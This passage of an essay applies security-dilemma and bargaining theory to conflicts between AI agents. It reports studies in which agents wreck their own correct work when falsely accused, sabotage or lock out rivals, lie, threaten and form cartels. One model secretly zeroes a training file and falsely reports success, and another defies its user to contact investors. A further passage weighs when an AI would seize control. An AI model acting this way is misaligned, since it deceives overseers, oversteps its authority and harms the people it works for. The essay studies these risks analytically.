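Many agents give in when accused instead of fighting back. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models by falsely blaming an agent's correct work for a later problem. The agent had evidence supporting its work but could not check the accusation, so it should have left the work alone and asked for proof. The worst model damaged its own work in 60% of runs. One agent recognised that deleting a setting would shut off a website's secure connections and deleted it anyway. Stronger models often gave in after finding the evidence that they were right.

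An accusation can therefore do as much damage as an attack, even if the accused agent keeps all its access. A hostile agent doesn't need to break into its rival's files if it can persuade the rival to ruin them. However, the accusations in these tests looked like feedback from colleagues or project documents, which agents probably accept more readily than complaints from a known competitor.

Other experiments also found little retaliation. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested small models in a game where players contribute to a common pot and can pay to punish one another. Human free riders retaliate against the cooperators who punish them. Among the models, the punishment a player received was almost unrelated to the punishment it gave in the next round.

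In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), two members of an agent's own group targeted it while the rest went along. Agents running on 13 of the 15 models had earlier shared with their group, but then kept 8 or 9 of every 10 points for themselves. Their trust did not return during three quiet rounds. In one model, the score for favouring the group was 2.3 if nobody did anything, but it recovered to 6.1 after the culprits apologised, 6.9 after they returned the points and 9.3 after the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them.

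These results are hard to reconcile with the sabotage in Anthropic's test. The most likely explanation is that rivals in that test were blocking the agents' urgent task, and the agents had administrator powers they could use to retaliate. An agent with neither an urgent task nor such powers may submit to a false accusation or withdraw. If so, the Bayesian example describes an agent with something to protect and the means to protect it, and overstates the danger from many of today's agents.

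### Acting for other people

So far the intervener has feared for itself. It may instead fear what the suspect will do to others.

Suppose an agent is certain that the suspect will never attack it. Leaving the suspect alone is worth 4 to the agent, minus 10 if the suspect harms people. If the chance of such harm is s, leaving the suspect alone is worth 4 − 10s on average. Intervening prevents the harm and is worth 3, so the agent will hold back only if s is at most 10%. An agent that feared only for itself would tolerate a one in three chance of attack.

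A promise from the suspect to leave the agent alone changes nothing here, because the agent already believed it would. The agent needs evidence that other people are safe from the suspect. Above 10%, the agent will act even against a counterpart sure to show it restraint, so to the suspect it behaves like a hostile agent, however good its reasons. It will also intervene again whenever its worry returns, which violates the simplifying assumption that a benign intervener stops after one lockout. The conflict is a misunderstanding if the suspect is harmless, and a real conflict of interests otherwise.

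*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes interveners of this kind in fictional workplaces, though they acted against people. In one run, GPT-5.5 helped a startup founder send investors a misleading notice, then found records suggesting that he was hiding a $35,000 payment to himself. It told the lawyer handling the company's closure, and after the founder ordered it to stop, it wrote to the investors too. A promise never to replace the agent would presumably have made no difference, since the people at risk were the investors.

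In another scenario the third party was an AI model. Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to a training run that it thought would leave the model unable to withdraw consent. The project lead overruled it and limited its right to post messages. Gemini reasoned that cancelling the run would alert the team, who would restart it. Instead, Gemini secretly replaced a file with zeros so the run finished normally but changed nothing, and it reported success. It admitted this only when the project lead asked directly.

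Gemini intervened in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11. The other eleven models intervened covertly only once in 220 runs, though several often blocked or changed the work and told the team, in as many as 13 of 20 runs. Lynch and colleagues searched for situations that would provoke such conduct, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. A hidden intervention looks exactly like sabotage to the team that discovers it. When an agent announces its intervention, the team at least learns who acted and why, which a saboteur would prefer to conceal.

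Developers mostly tell their models not to do either. Lynch and colleagues quote OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rules for model behaviour, as telling models not to act as "an enforcer of laws or morality". Anthropic's constitution for Claude steers it towards raising concerns or declining the task. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues that agents should be able to blow the whistle for the public good if somebody verifies their reports and guards against false ones.

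Developers' policies on when agents may intervene also affect how an intervention looks to its target. If benign agents reliably did no more than refuse to take part, almost every lockout or act of sabotage would come from a hostile or faulty agent, and targets would be right to treat it as an attack. If developers allow agents to act on behalf of others, the target knows that an intervention could be innocent, but must also expect that more moves may follow.

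## When is the fear justified?

Some agents are right to fear others, because attackers do take over agents and developers sometimes fail to instil the values they intended. Scholars of international relations have long argued about how often the fear behind a conflict is accurate. Some critics of the spiral model say that conflict needs a real aggressor, while others say that fear is enough to cause conflict and is always reasonable.

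### Do wars need a real aggressor?

The American political scientist Randall Schweller took the first view in *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias* (1996). Neorealists explain what states do by the lack of any government above them, and many assume that states mainly want to survive. Schweller argued that such states would have no reason to fear one another, just as people in a town that has never had a burglary would have no reason to buy locks. If states arm, he reasoned, some state must want more than safety, and arming against it is prudent. In his view, there is no security dilemma once a greedy state exists.

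Schweller is right that fear needs somebody to be afraid of. That aggressor must exist somewhere, or people must believe that it does, but it need not be a party to the conflict. In the arms-race example based on Baliga and Sjöström's model, nobody would build if everyone knew that no player was hostile. But when 1% of players were hostile, everyone built, and about 98% of the resulting races were between two benign players.

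Charles Glaser, in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, adds that a greedy state may also feel unsafe, and a neighbour's restraint may reduce its fear more than it encourages its ambition. He rejects unilateral concessions outright only when the greedy state already feels secure. He also notes that a state that wants only safety may see a reason to expand once it faces a greedy rival, so a party's aggressive conduct does not show that it was aggressive to begin with.

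In *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing* (1997), Andrew Kydd agreed with part of Schweller's conclusion. He argued that states seeking only security rarely fight each other, because they can usually recognise one another. His clearest case is mature democracies, whose policy debates reveal the country's motives because they are too open for a government to stage for foreigners.

Openness can also mislead the party that relies on it. Glaser describes a democracy that wrongly believes its peaceful motives are obvious to everyone and so, like Dean Acheson, misjudges its rival's fear. A developer that publishes its agent's guidelines could make the same mistake if other agents have not read them or do not believe them.

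### Can anyone know enough to relax?

John Mearsheimer is the best-known proponent of offensive realism, which expects states to seek as much power as they can get. He assumes that no authority stands above the great powers, that each can hurt the others, and that none can ever be certain what another intends. He concludes that a state that wants to survive should take power when it can. He regards even Germany's and Japan's attempts to conquer their regions as reasonable gambles for security.

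Rosato (2026) argues in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* that great powers always face the dilemma and that it almost invariably makes them compete. Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) replied in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* to an earlier article in which he argued that great powers' intentions are inscrutable. Harvard's Belfer Center has published an argument similar to Rosato's about the United States and China, concluding that neither will be able to avoid fierce competition.

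The argument is weakest where it moves from "never certain" to "assume the worst". Glaser points out that uncertainty alone gives a state no reason to think worse of its rival, and that assuming the worst leads to needlessly provocative policies. An agent with a trust threshold of two thirds should hold back even if it sees a 25% chance of attack. Worst-case thinking makes sense only if the threshold is close to 100%, as it is when a betrayal would be catastrophic.

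Mearsheimer's conclusion depends as much on the damage a betrayal would do as on what states can know about each other's intentions. Defensive realists such as Kenneth Waltz think large states are hard to destroy, so these states can safely wait for clear evidence.

Offensive realists also doubt that good conduct can reveal good intentions. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe this as a "Goldilocks problem". Benign states are too frightened to show restraint when it is dangerous, and hostile states also show it when it is safe, in order to deceive.

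Kydd's answer is a model in which two parties meet twice, and the first meeting is worth α times as much as the second. Yoder and Haynes use these payoffs:

| Outcome | Benign agent | Hostile agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both show restraint | 2 | 1 |
| It attacks, the other holds back | 1 | 2 |
| Both attack | 0 | 0 |
| It holds back, the other attacks | −1 | −1 |

Let t be the probability each agent assigns to the other being benign. Suppose that at the first meeting benign agents hold back and hostile ones attack, and that at the second meeting a benign agent trusts the other only if it held back.

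A hostile agent that attacks at the first meeting expects a payoff of 2tα and nothing later. If it pretends to be benign, it expects (2t − 1)α from the first meeting and 2t from betraying a trusting counterpart at the second. It will therefore attack at the first meeting, and so reveal that it is hostile, if α is at least 2t.

A benign agent expects a payoff of (3t − 1)α + 2t from holding back and tα from attacking. If t is below one half, it will hold back as long as α is at most 2t / (1 − 2t).

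The first meeting therefore separates the benign from the hostile when

2t ≤ α ≤ 2t / (1 − 2t)

The upper limit is always above the lower one, so a suitable stake exists however little the agents trust each other. But the range of suitable stakes shrinks quickly as trust falls.

| Initial trust (t) | Lowest stake that exposes a hostile agent | Highest stake a benign agent will risk |
|---|---|---|
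| 30% | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.11 |

A stake of 0.3 is too frightening for benign agents when trust is 10%, but too small to get hostile agents to reveal themselves when trust is 20%. To choose a stake that works, two strangers would have to know quite precisely how much they distrust each other.

Yoder and Haynes had people play this game in a laboratory. As Kydd predicted, benign players recognised each other best at intermediate stakes. But they cooperated much less often than the model predicts, and low initial trust did more harm than it should have. Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism fails as an account of rational states but may still describe how people behave.

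Kydd's two parties do not change between meetings. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, shows why growing power makes a state's intentions harder to judge. A hostile state that is weak but rising has good reason to behave well, because bad behaviour would provoke opposition while others can still stop it. American observers learned little from China's cooperation with American-led institutions in the early 2000s, since a hostile China would probably have done the same.

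Suppose an agent thinks there is a 20% chance that its counterpart is hostile, and a benign counterpart would certainly cooperate. If a hostile one would also cooperate 95% of the time because it is still weak, cooperation lowers the agent's estimate only to 19%. If a hostile one would cooperate just 30% of the time because it is strong enough to get away with betrayal, cooperation lowers the estimate to 7%. Kydd is right that benign parties can be recognisable, but the useful evidence comes from moments when a hostile party could have profited by behaving badly. Such moments are rare for an AI agent that expects an upgrade soon or knows that people are watching it.

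### Mistaken fear, disputes and enmity

Knowing another agent's values would not always bring peace, because the values may really clash. Agents with different values can come into conflict in three ways:

- **Mistaken fear.** Their ends are compatible and only their beliefs are wrong. One agent archives a company's records and another tidies its servers. Each could do its whole job beside the other, but each cuts the other's access because it expects sabotage.
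- **A dispute.** Their ends compete, as when both want the same computing time, but some bargain would leave both better off than a fight.
- **Enmity.** One agent's ends include the other's defeat.

A security dilemma is a pure spiral only when the fear is mistaken. Yoder explains that a party in a security dilemma wants to show that its goals are compatible with the other's, whereas a party in a dispute wants to seem determined and may exaggerate how much it wants. So an agent that makes a threat in a dispute may be bargaining and would much prefer a deal. Schelling observed that such threats need a promise attached, since "stop or I'll shoot" works only if the other side believes that stopping will save it.

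Two parties can be in several of these relations at once. In Yoder's example, the United States bargains with China over Taiwan while unsure what China wants for the international order. An observer may not be able to tell which issue motivated a particular move, and a party with hostile aims will attribute its bad conduct to whichever issue the observer cares about least.

### Why bargains fail

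In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational parties ever fight. Fighting destroys something, so a settlement that reflects the likely result of a fight should leave both better off.

Suppose agents A and B both want 100 hours of computing time. A would win a fight 60% of the time, and fighting would cost each of them the equivalent of 10 hours. A then expects 50 hours from a fight and B expects 30. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 hours is better for both than fighting. In general, if A wins with probability p and the costs are a and b, as shares of the prize, A's share x can lie anywhere in the range

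p − a ≤ x ≤ p + b

Fearon's main explanations for why the parties may miss this range are private information and the difficulty of making binding promises.

Private information matters when A knows its own strength but B has to guess it. If B thinks A would win only 30% of the time, B expects 60 hours from a fight and will leave A at most 40. A knows it can expect 50 from a fight, so it fights. A could tell B how strong it is, but a weak A would say the same thing.

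Promises fail to prevent a fight when power is about to shift. Suppose the hours are for next month, and before then A will get an upgrade that lets it win 95% of fights. Today A promises B 40 hours, but after the upgrade it could insist on at least 85, and nobody would make it keep its promise. B can expect 30 hours if it attacks now and at most 15 if it waits, so it attacks, even though both agents know everything about each other and neither wants to fight.

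Some prizes cannot be divided, like the finished program that Anthropic's three agents each wanted in a different language. The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda, drawing on the political scientist Robert Powell, describes using a lottery instead. If both parties trust a simulator that shows A winning a fight 60% of the time, they can draw lots at those odds. A then expects 60 hours instead of the 50 it would expect from fighting, and B expects 40 instead of 30. The lottery works only if the loser accepts the result, so disputes over indivisible prizes are mostly another problem of keeping promises.

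The foundation's agenda applies this reasoning to advanced AI. Agents that can examine parts of each other's workings could have less private information, and agents that can modify themselves might be able to make promises that they cannot later break. But they could also use this ability to make threats. In the game of Chicken, a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, so each has a reason to do it first. Two AI agents could likewise race to commit themselves to incompatible demands. Transparency may help an agent catch its rival preparing such a commitment, but it could also encourage these commitments, since they are only worth making if the rival can see them.

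Two agents that know everything about each other can still end up fighting. To prevent this, they need a better way to commit to a deal or an outsider to enforce it. Reassurance about motives won't help, because neither agent is mistaken about the other's.

### Do different values make agents enemies?

Enmity can eliminate Fearon's bargaining range. Suppose A also values destroying B at 40 hours and would do so if it won. A's 60% chance of winning means this adds 24 hours to the value of a fight, so A wants at least 74 hours to keep the peace, but B will give up no more than 70. If A valued destroying B at only 30 hours, it would settle for 68, and a narrow range of deals would remain. Even an enemy may keep the peace if it would lose enough by fighting, which is how deterrence is meant to work.

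An agent might want another's defeat without any malice, because the other would use its power for different ends. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has examined this possibility in his writing on "value fragility", the claim that if two powerful agents with slightly different values each pursued those values to the extreme, each would find the other's future almost worthless. If this claim is true, humans would see the success of an AI with slightly different values as a near-total loss, and the AI would see human success the same way.

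Carlsmith does not think this alone makes them enemies. An agent deciding whether to seize control also has to consider what it would get from peace, its chance of success, how much it dislikes a failed attempt, and whether it has scruples about the steps involved. Suppose winning is worth 100 to an agent and failure is worth 0. If peace is worth 90, it should attack only if its chance of success is above 90%. If its values are so different from everyone else's that peace is worth only 5, a chance above 5% is enough.

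Similar values give little protection against an agent that can win easily. An agent that gets 99 out of 100 from peace would still gain the last point by attacking if it were certain to succeed and had no scruples. Carlsmith concludes that value fragility matters most for agents whose attacks might well fail.

He also gives reasons peace may be worth a lot to an agent with unusual values. It might get nearly all it wants from a small share of the world's resources. It may have short-term goals, or care about avoiding certain actions as well as about results. If it won a conflict, it might have to share the gains with allies who have different values. Credible commitments to share power could ease the conflict further. He is unsure whether a balance of power among many agents would reassure an agent whose values no other agent shares.

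Agents with different values become enemies when at least one of them wants nearly everything, expects little from peace and has some chance of winning. Two office agents that can only edit spreadsheets have little to fight over, even if they would build very different worlds given the chance, but they might have a great deal to fight over if they controlled an economy.

### What each mistake costs

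An agent that cannot tell which kind of counterpart it faces risks either reassuring a hostile one or opposing a benign one.

The table compares these mistakes over ten meetings, with a payoff of 4, 3, 2 or 0 in each. The agent either starts with restraint and then copies the other's last move, or attacks every time. A benign counterpart also starts with restraint and then copies, while a hostile one always attacks.

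| | Total against a benign counterpart | Total against a hostile counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm lasts one meeting:** start with restraint | 40 | 18 |
| Attack every time | 21 | 20 |
| **A successful surprise attack is permanent:** start with restraint | 40 | 0 |
| Attack every time | 30 | 20 |

When the harm from a surprise attack is temporary, an agent loses 2 points by trusting a hostile counterpart and 19 by attacking a benign one. Starting with restraint is then worthwhile if the agent sees at least a 10% chance that the other is benign. When the harm is permanent, the agent loses 20 points by trusting wrongly and 10 by attacking wrongly, so it should start with restraint only if it is at least two thirds sure that the other is benign.

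Attacking a benign agent is also a harder mistake to discover than trusting a hostile one. An agent that trusts a hostile counterpart will usually find out when it is attacked. If it attacks a benign agent, the other fights back, which looks like confirmation that the attack was justified.

### What evidence could tell them apart

Ordinary hostile conduct is poor evidence of an agent's motives, because a frightened agent, an agent pressing a claim and an enemy may all cut off a rival's access. Their behaviour should differ more when circumstances change. The predictions below follow from what each agent would want, and experimenters could test them.

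| What happens | Mistaken fear | Dispute | Enmity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trusted outsider guarantees the agent's safety | It drops its defences | It keeps pressing its claim | It uses the protection to prepare an attack |
| The other side offers a fair share of the prize | It shows little interest, because the prize was not its worry | It accepts or haggles | It refuses, or takes the share and continues the conflict |
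| It gains the upper hand at no risk | It restores the other's access once it feels safe | It takes the prize and stops | It finishes the other off |
| A credible promise would bind both sides | It agrees readily | It agrees if the terms suit it | It agrees only if it can cheat or would lose a fight |

A patient enemy could imitate the behavior in the first column for as long as it expected to grow stronger. Yoder notes that the greediest states often don't do this, because they value getting what they want now more than avoiding opposition. A moderately hostile agent is therefore harder to detect than an extremely hostile one.

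Of the behaviors in the table, what an agent does after gaining the upper hand is the hardest to fake, because an enemy that gives up a sure win also gives up the purpose of pretending. By this measure, the copies of Claude that reversed the lockouts they had imposed in Anthropic's test were probably not enemies of the other copies, though a copy that suspected it was being tested might have had another reason to reverse its lockout.

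## What should an agent do when it suspects another?

An agent that suspects another has to avoid provoking a benign agent or giving in to a hostile one. If it can survive misjudging the other, it does best to start with restraint and retaliate when attacked, but let some attacks pass. If a single attack could destroy it, it has to rely on measures it can undo and on people who can settle the dispute.

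### Copying the other's last move

A simple rule is tit-for-tat, in which an agent shows restraint first and then copies the other side's last move. It won the computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod, an American political scientist, ran around 1980. An agent that follows it never attacks first, and a hostile counterpart can't exploit it twice in a row.

Its weakness is mistakes. Take a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a lone attack pays 5, mutual restraint 3, mutual attack 1, and holding back while the other attacks 0. Two agents playing tit-for-tat are at peace until A attacks by accident in round 10. In round 11 B copies the attack, while A copies B's earlier restraint. In round 12 they swap roles, and they go on taking turns, each averaging 2.5 a round. Only another mistake can break the pattern, and it is as likely to leave both attacking as to restore peace. In the long run the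 pair spends a quarter of its rounds at peace, half taking turns and a quarter in mutual attack:

¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25

Making mistakes rarer does not raise this average. If each agent errs 1% of the time, spells of peace and spells of alternating attacks both last about 50 rounds. At 0.1%, both last about 500. Rarer mistakes help only agents whose dealings end before the first mistake is likely.

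An agent that knows its mistake started a feud can end it by accepting one retaliation without answering it, which game theorists call contrition. This fails when the other agent retaliates after misreading restraint as hostility, because the first agent then sees an unprovoked attack. In Payne's nuclear simulations, the models that had accidents knew about them, but none explained them.

### Forgiving one attack in three

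In *Tit for Tat in Heterogeneous Populations* (1992), Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated a population of competing strategies in which the successful ones spread. Exploiters did well at first, then strategies close to tit-for-tat overtook them, and finally a more forgiving version replaced those. An agent playing this "generous tit-for-tat" always answers restraint with restraint, but lets about one attack in three go unanswered.

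The figure of one third comes from what a would-be cheat stands to gain. Let q be the chance that the victim forgives. A counterpart that attacks once gains 5 − 3 = 2. If it then returns to restraint, it meets retaliation with probability 1 − q, and in that case gets 0 where it would have had 3. Attacking doesn't pay as long as

3(1 − q) ≥ 2, or q ≤ ⅓

If the other agent forgives a share q of attacks, an agent that attacks in every round averages 5q + (1 − q) points. That stays below the 3 points per round it would get from peace as long as q is less than a half, so the first limit, one third, is stricter. Forgiving more than a third of attacks makes cheating profitable, and forgiving less prolongs feuds for no gain. At one third, a single mistake disturbs the peace for about three rounds instead of 50.

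The table compares five rules when every agent errs 1% of the time, except a hostile agent that always attacks. The figures are long-run averages per round.

| Rule | Both agents use it | Against an agent that always attacks | What that attacker earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always hold back | 2.99 | 0.01 | 4.96 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 2.97 | 0.66 | 2.35 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 0.99 | 1.04 |
| Hold back until the first attack, then fight for ever | 1.03 | 0.99 | 1.04 |
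| Always attack | 1.03 | 0.99 | 1.04 |

Generosity earns 0.72 more a round than strict tit-for-tat among agents that share the rule, and 0.33 less against a constant attacker. It is the better choice unless more than about 69% of counterparts are constant attackers. A greedy agent that can work out its own earnings will also keep the peace with a generous one, because peace earns it 2.97 a round and attacking earns it 2.35.

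All of this assumes that the victim of an attack can still retaliate in the next round. Suppose instead that each attack has a probability k of disabling its victim for good, and that the attacker does as well without the victim as at peace with it. The condition becomes

3(1 − k)(1 − q) ≥ 2

If k is 20%, the agent can forgive at most one attack in six and still deter attacks. At one third it can't forgive any, and above that even strict tit-for-tat no longer deters a single opportunistic attack. On a shared server, k may be close to 1, in which case a rule about how to respond to an attack is little use because the victim will rarely be able to respond.

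### Announced concessions

Tit-for-tat also gives poor advice to agents already in conflict, since two agents that copy each other's attacks will keep attacking until one of them slips. Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, wanted a way out of that position for the United States and the Soviet Union. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) he proposed a policy he called GRIT, for graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction. A government that follows it does these things:

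1. It announces that it is going to make a series of concessions in order to reduce tension.
2. It makes a small one on the date it gave, in a form the other side can check.
3. It invites a response but doesn't make the concession depend on getting one.
4. It continues for a while even if no response comes, and takes larger steps if the other side reciprocates.
5. It keeps its power to retaliate throughout. If the other side takes advantage, it responds just enough to restore the earlier position.

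GRIT differs from generous tit-for-tat in that a government following Osgood's strategy announces and explains each concession before carrying it out. A generous tit-for-tat agent forgives at random and without comment, so its counterpart may mistake forgiveness for weakness or an oversight.

President Kennedy came close to this in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not be the first to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The Soviet Union responded with gestures of its own, and within two months the two governments and Britain had signed a treaty banning such tests. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni later called this "the Kennedy experiment", but the gestures may not have been the only cause of the treaty, since the Cuban missile crisis had given both sides other reasons to reduce tensions. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the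 United States to do the same, but the Americans kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed its own tests in early 1987.

Two agents using this method might start out locked out of ten shared folders by each other. One reopens a single folder and tells the other which one and why, while keeping a backup and the power to close the folder again. If the other agent reciprocates, they reopen two more, then four, then the last three. If it abuses the first concession, it can damage a tenth of the work, most of which can be recovered from the backup. The process took Kennedy and Khrushchev a summer, but two agents could finish it in a few minutes.

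GRIT is weakest at the end, because a patient hostile agent would return every small concession and attack after the largest. The backup therefore has to stay in place after the final step. An agent that could not survive having even its first concession exploited can't use GRIT at all.

### Measures an agent can undo

The agent has a third choice besides restraint and attack. It can pause the shared work in a way that it or a person can easily reverse, tell the suspect what it has done and why, and ask a human to decide.

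To see what this changes, return to the benign agent with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0 and a trust threshold of two thirds. Suppose pausing is worth 3.7 to it if the counterpart would have held back, because the work is merely late, and 1.5 if the counterpart would have attacked. Then the best choice depends as follows on p, the chance of restraint:

- below 42%, attack
- from 42% to 83%, pause
- above 83%, hold back

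Between 42% and 67%, the agent pauses its counterpart instead of attacking, which spares some benign agents. Between 67% and 83%, it pauses counterparts it would otherwise have left alone. Adding a gentle option therefore leads to fewer attacks but more interventions, and each intervention may look hostile to somebody.

Pausing helps only if the counterpart doesn't treat it as an attack. If it did, and pausing were worth only 3 to the agent even with a benign counterpart, pausing would not be the best choice at any value of p. This is a practical reason to announce the pause and explain it. However, an explanation also warns a hostile suspect, which may then destroy evidence. An agent can limit that risk by saving the logs first, telling the suspect about the pause immediately, and sending the detailed accusation only to the human.

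### What developers tell their models

*Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, including towards other agents. Claude should be courteous to agents that are courteous in return. It doesn't have to obey them, and it can treat them "with suspicion if it becomes clear they are being adversarial". If Claude negotiates against another agent, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. Anthropic also wants Claude to report rogue behaviour by other AIs to the people it works for.

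Like tit-for-tat, this approach starts with cooperation, but Claude needs strong evidence before it changes its conduct. The copies of Claude that fought over one program suspected sabotage on much weaker evidence. Anthropic leaves Claude to judge what it may do when it suspects another agent, and what should end the suspicion.

If a user's message contains unverified text that seems to come from the operator (the business deploying Claude), Anthropic wants Claude to be more wary of the text if it would loosen Claude's behaviour than if it would make Claude more cautious. If Claude applied the same reasoning to other agents, it would be more likely to obey a rival's forged order to stand down than a forged order to attack. That would prevent fights, but it would also make Claude easier to fool into standing down.

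The constitution is clearest where one agent directs another. A Claude that manages subagents counts as their operator or user, and should treat what they send back as information, not orders. Cases involving agents of equal standing are harder. In an August 2026 study of multi-agent systems, Anthropic found that agents work well when they can treat each other as tools, but struggle when they meet as long-lived peers with their own goals. The company has said it will probably add guidance on such settings. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the document barely considers communication between agents or between models. An agent also can't safely infer much from learning that another agent is a Claude model, since Anthropic notes that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the constitution.

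OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) restricted what models could do on their own initiative. It barred them from pursuing self-preservation or the accumulation of computing power and data as ends in themselves, which would remove two motives for striking first. Models could not hack or deceive without explicit authorisation. They had to favour actions that disrupted other people as little as possible and that they could reverse themselves, and to make backups and keep records before doing anything permanent. Any subagents had to work within the same limits and obey orders to stop. An agent that followed these rules would hardly ever lock out a stranger's agent.

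OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining under human oversight. Zvi Mowshowitz, who compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), writes that models must now support attempts to correct or shut them down and flag any evidence of misalignment or compromised oversight, which would seem to cover another agent's misconduct as well as their own. They also must not get round a restriction by delegating the forbidden act.

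OpenAI has, however, loosened its rule on limiting side effects. The rule used to be at the "root" level, which nobody can override, but users can now explicitly set it aside. Mowshowitz regrets this, though he reports an AI model's opinion that it changes little, given what users could already authorise. It could matter in a dispute between agents, because the user who can waive the rule is a party to the dispute and the agent harmed by the waiver belongs to somebody else.

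Both companies mostly prefer that their models indulge a hostile agent rather than provoke a benign one. That is sensible as long as a person can reverse most of the damage.

### Whether a human can decide in time

An agent that refers every doubt to a human may get worse decisions on the doubts that matter, because reviewers may rush or approve cases automatically. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each of which refers two suspicions a day to a person, and each case takes ten minutes. The company would need 42 people working eight-hour days just to review them, and a smaller staff would have to hurry. OpenAI warned in the 2025 version of its rules that asking users to confirm trivial steps could teach them to approve everything automatically.

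An agent issuing a command every second could issue 600 during a careful ten-minute review. No reviewer can prevent harm at that speed, but an automatic pause can keep things as they are until the reviewer arrives. During the flash crash of May 2010, according to American regulators' report, an exchange's software stopped trading in the main stock-index futures contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover, though many individual shares kept falling for several more minutes. The pause applied to every trader, so nobody had to work out first who was at fault.

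A platform that hosts agents could freeze disputed files for everyone, keep the last version that nobody contested, and call a person. It couldn't do this to a payment system or a hospital's records, which have to stay in use. A hostile agent could also demand freezes to stall its rivals, so the platform would need to penalise baseless requests, much as Ye and Steinhardt's reputation scheme penalises false reports.

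Freezing and referral both get harder when the agents answer to different companies. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* describes a framework that sorts these systems by who controls the agents. In its first tier, one organisation governs every agent and can act on the whole system alone. Outside that tier, a person who receives a referral can stop only their own company's agent. They hear only that agent's account, probably can't see the other agent's logs, and have a commercial reason to believe their own.

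The parties can avoid some of this conflict by agreeing beforehand who may freeze shared work and who will judge disputes, or by working on a platform whose operator can do both. Without either, a person can still order their own agent to stand down. This stops the fighting if the other agent is benign, but if it isn't, the company whose agent stood down bears the loss.

### Training agents not to be exploited

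Developers also affect these responses through training, often without meaning to. The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that after Anthropic trained Claude to resist adversarial agents, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated contest between vending businesses. Anthropic blamed this training together with some business-specific training. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left out both for Opus 4.8, but because it removed them at the same time, it's unclear how much each contributed.

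The resistance training could have taught the agents to threaten rivals. If a developer rewards an agent for the money it keeps, threatening a rival before the rival can cheat earns as much as refusing to be cheated. The foundation adds that agents under pressure to resist exploitation may cling harder to their current goals and become less willing to accept correction from people. Referring suspicions to humans depends on that willingness.

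Training agents to cooperate also carries risks. OpenAI believes that training its models to work as subagents helped teach them to defer to other agents. In the swarm that broke into the AI company Hugging Face, one agent cited "peers doing it" in its reasoning as a reason to continue. Adding a second model to catch bad behaviour during training is not a simple fix either. The Cooperative AI Foundation argues that agents will learn to threaten and lie more subtly as long as doing so earns high rewards.

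Part of the trouble may be which opponents agents are trained and tested against. Defences against malicious agents can make a group cooperate less in its ordinary work, and a test that counts only blocked attacks won't detect this. In the table of five rules, an agent that always attacks does exactly as well against a hostile opponent as one that plays tit-for-tat, and better than a generous one. A developer that trained its agents only against exploiters couldn't distinguish always attacking from tit-for-tat, and would reward the agents least able to get along with a benign counterpart that makes a mistake.

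## Can an agent prove good intentions by what it says and does?

An agent can rarely prove its good intentions, but it can offer evidence, which is stronger the harder it would be for a hostile agent to fake. A promise of good behaviour is therefore very weak evidence. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that an agent is hostile. If all agents would say "I mean no harm", hearing it leaves the estimate at 20%. If one in ten hostile agents stayed silent and all other agents said it, hearing it would lower the estimate only to about 18%. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk, because the speaker gives up nothing by making them and a hostile agent could make them just as easily.

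An agent can't prove its good intentions by truthfully stating them. The Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* (2022) gives the example of a video in which NATO described itself as a purely defensive alliance with no designs on Russia. That description may be accurate, but an alliance that did have designs on Russia would have released the same video.

Declarations from AI agents are even weaker evidence of good intentions. Any language model can write a friendly message, and an attacker who has taken over an agent can have it write in its usual style. An agent may also be wrong about what it would do.

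Talk helps more when the listener can check it or the speaker has nothing to gain by lying. The copies of Claude that called a truce told each other that they had conflicting orders, and the competing versions of the program on the server supported this claim. In Chupilkin's games, the option of sending messages reduced the number of wars, although their content could hardly have mattered.

### What makes a signal costly

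A costly signal is an action that a benign agent can afford and a hostile one would not find worthwhile. Kydd built his account of reassurance on such signals. The condition is easy to state. Let V be what an agent gains by being trusted, b what the signal costs a benign agent, and h what it costs a hostile one. The signal separates the two kinds of agent when

b < V < h

Suppose two agents share a server and both hold administrator rights. Being trusted is worth 3 to any agent, benign or hostile, because it opens up joint work. A benign agent loses 1 by giving up its rights, since it will have to ask for help with some jobs. A hostile agent loses 4, because it faces the same inconvenience and also loses the chance to strike, which is worth 3 to it. Giving up the rights in exchange for trust would therefore leave a benign agent 2 better off and a hostile agent 1 worse off, so only a benign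 agent does it. An observer who knows these payoffs can conclude that any agent that gives up its rights is benign.

With slightly different numbers, the observer could learn nothing from the signal. If the lost chance to strike were worth only 1, the hostile agent would lose 2 in total by giving up its rights, so it would give them up too. If the benign agent stood to lose 3.5, neither kind would give up its rights.

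A hidden second account has the same effect. If the hostile agent secretly keeps a share r of its power to strike, giving up the rights costs it

1 + 3(1 − r)

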